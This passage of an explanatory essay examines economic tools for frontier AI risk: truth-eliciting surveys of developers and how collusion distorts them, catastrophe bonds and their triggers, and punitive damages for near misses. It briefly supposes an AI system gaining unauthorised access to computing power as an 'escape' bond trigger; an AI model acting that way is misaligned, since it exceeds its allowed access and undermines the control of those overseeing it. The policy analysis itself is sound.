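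Suppose experts are asked whether a model is dangerous. Before seeing any evidence, they all think there is a 50% chance that it is. They also know that 60% of experts will have seen a warning sign if the model is dangerous, and 20% if it isn't. An expert who has seen a sign should put the chance of danger at 75% and predict that half of the experts will say yes. An expert who hasn't should put it at 33% and predict that a third will say yes.

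If the model is dangerous and everyone answers honestly, 60% of experts say yes, while the average prediction is about 43%. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, it earns 0.34 points. If the model isn't dangerous, only 20% say yes, and that answer loses 0.59 points. No expert knows in advance which case is true, so each has to weigh both possibilities.

| | Expected points for "yes" | Expected points for "no" |
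|---|---|---|
| Expert who has seen a warning sign | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expert who hasn't | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. An expert who has seen a warning sign should say yes even though most others may well say no.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest in large online surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, thinks the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for policy. One reason is that people can't respond to a reward they don't understand, and most of these methods are very hard to explain.

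Developers would also care about their fees, not just their survey rewards. Suppose one developer has seen a warning sign, and reporting it would raise its fee by $2.5 million. Honesty earns it 0.3 points more than lying, so each point would have to be worth over $8 million to outweigh the higher fee. Trout suggests either making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The second option is cheaper, but it would give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models.

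Developers could also distort the scores by colluding. Suppose the model is dangerous and colluding developers make up 30% of the respondents. The colluders all say "no" and predict that 90% will say "yes". As a result, 58% of respondents say "no", while the average prediction for "no" is only 33%. The false answer earns 0.55 points, and an honest "yes" loses 0.24. The colluders lose points for their bad predictions, but their lower fees could easily outweigh that loss.

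If the colluders were only 10% of the respondents, the honest answer would still score higher. Trout therefore wants a vast majority of independent experts, heavy fines for collusion, and rewards for whistleblowers. But extreme predictions strongly affect a geometric mean. If the same 10% predicted that 99% of respondents would say yes, "no" would again score higher than "yes", although the colluders would receive a much larger penalty for their predictions.

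*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), describing Prelec's work, also notes that honesty is rewarded less when people already know what others think. Trout would forbid participants to survey experts just before the official survey, but earlier surveys would still be public, such as the 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites.

A more basic problem is that the survey would probably miss safety information that only one company has, though it could be good at combining hints that many experts have noticed. The proof that honesty pays assumes a large group of respondents who start with the same beliefs and receive the same general kind of evidence, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). A developer that has just had a secret near miss doesn't fit this assumption,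 because nobody else has seen anything like it.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with several backers. In its standard form, the scheme adds $12 million of public money to a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers, but nothing to one that gets $4 million from a single developer. Developers would have less reason to wait for others to pay for research that helps them all. This scheme needs protection against collusion too, since developers could agree to back one another's projects.

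### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond avoids the risk that the payer will go bankrupt, because investors hand over the money before any disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster met the contract's conditions, called the trigger, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

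The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the money each year and a yearly return of 10% to 14%, because investors would want to be well compensated for such an uncertain risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The larger amount would cover 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. The market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to the proposal, but even that would be well below what Trout thinks insurers could cover.

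A trigger that matches the actual loss is also hard to write. Suppose a bond pays when an AI system gains unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power. It could pay for an escape that harmed nobody, and pay nothing if a terrorist used the system's advice to make a virus. A trigger based on court awards would match legal damages more closely, but victims might wait years for payment. A bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a set total. This would avoid arguments about who caused each loss, but weaken each developer's incentive to prevent losses.

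The proposal suggests combining triggers, so that a measurable event would set the money aside and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would prevent payments for harmless events, but it wouldn't help after a disaster that never met the first trigger.

To reward safety, the developer's payments would rise or fall with a public index of its safety practices, calculated by independent organisations. Investors would want the index to be accurate because they could lose their money if the developer was dangerous. But they would have no inspectors of their own inside the company, so a problem it hid from its auditors wouldn't affect the price.

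Investors already buy catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, partly because those disasters have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall. According to the proposal, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, and if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not know how to judge the danger.

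### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other proposal is for courts to add punitive damages when an accident could have gone much worse, as he suggests for cases like the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't require anyone to pay after a catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, he imagines an accident that had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk would add $1 billion to the damages. The second would add $80 billion, even counting only the eight billion people now alive.

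Almost all of this award depends on an estimate that nobody can check. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in ten million, the $80 billion would become $8 billion. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate in each case, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. This works if the developer can pay, but if it has only $10 billion, awards that are too high can't make up for those that are too low.

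Trout also objects that small accidents which reliably indicate uninsurable risks may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety.

A developer might also learn to avoid the accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it has a 0.01% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million a year. It also has a 2% chance a year of a near miss, and juries add $5 billion to the damages each time. The developer can spend $30 million a year on one of two measures.

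| Measure | Effect | Yearly saving if the award stays at $5 billion | Yearly saving if juries adjust the award correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Halves the chance of a near miss but not of the disaster | $50 million | Nothing |
| Containment | Halves the chance of the disaster but not of a near miss | Nothing | $50 million |

With a fixed award, the developer buys the filter, and the disaster remains just as likely. A well-informed jury would raise the award to $10 billion after the developer installed the filter, because each near miss would then represent more of the hidden risk. If the developer had installed containment instead, the jury would lower the award to $2.5 billion. Weil's proposal allows for this by setting higher punitive damages where the precautions against an accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and lower ones where they wouldn't. But the jury would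 have to know how each measure worked, probably from the developer's own files and from experts who disagreed.

Hiding the near miss could be cheaper than either measure. A company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach might have stayed silent if it had expected to pay an extra $5 billion.

American courts also can't award damages like these in most cases today. They require malice or recklessness before they add punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the size of punitive damages relative to the actual damages. If the limit were nine times, a court could award at most $180 million in punitive damages for a near miss that caused $20 million of damage, far less than the $5 billion in the example. Trout says Weil's plan would require a major change in legal doctrine, affecting all of tort law.
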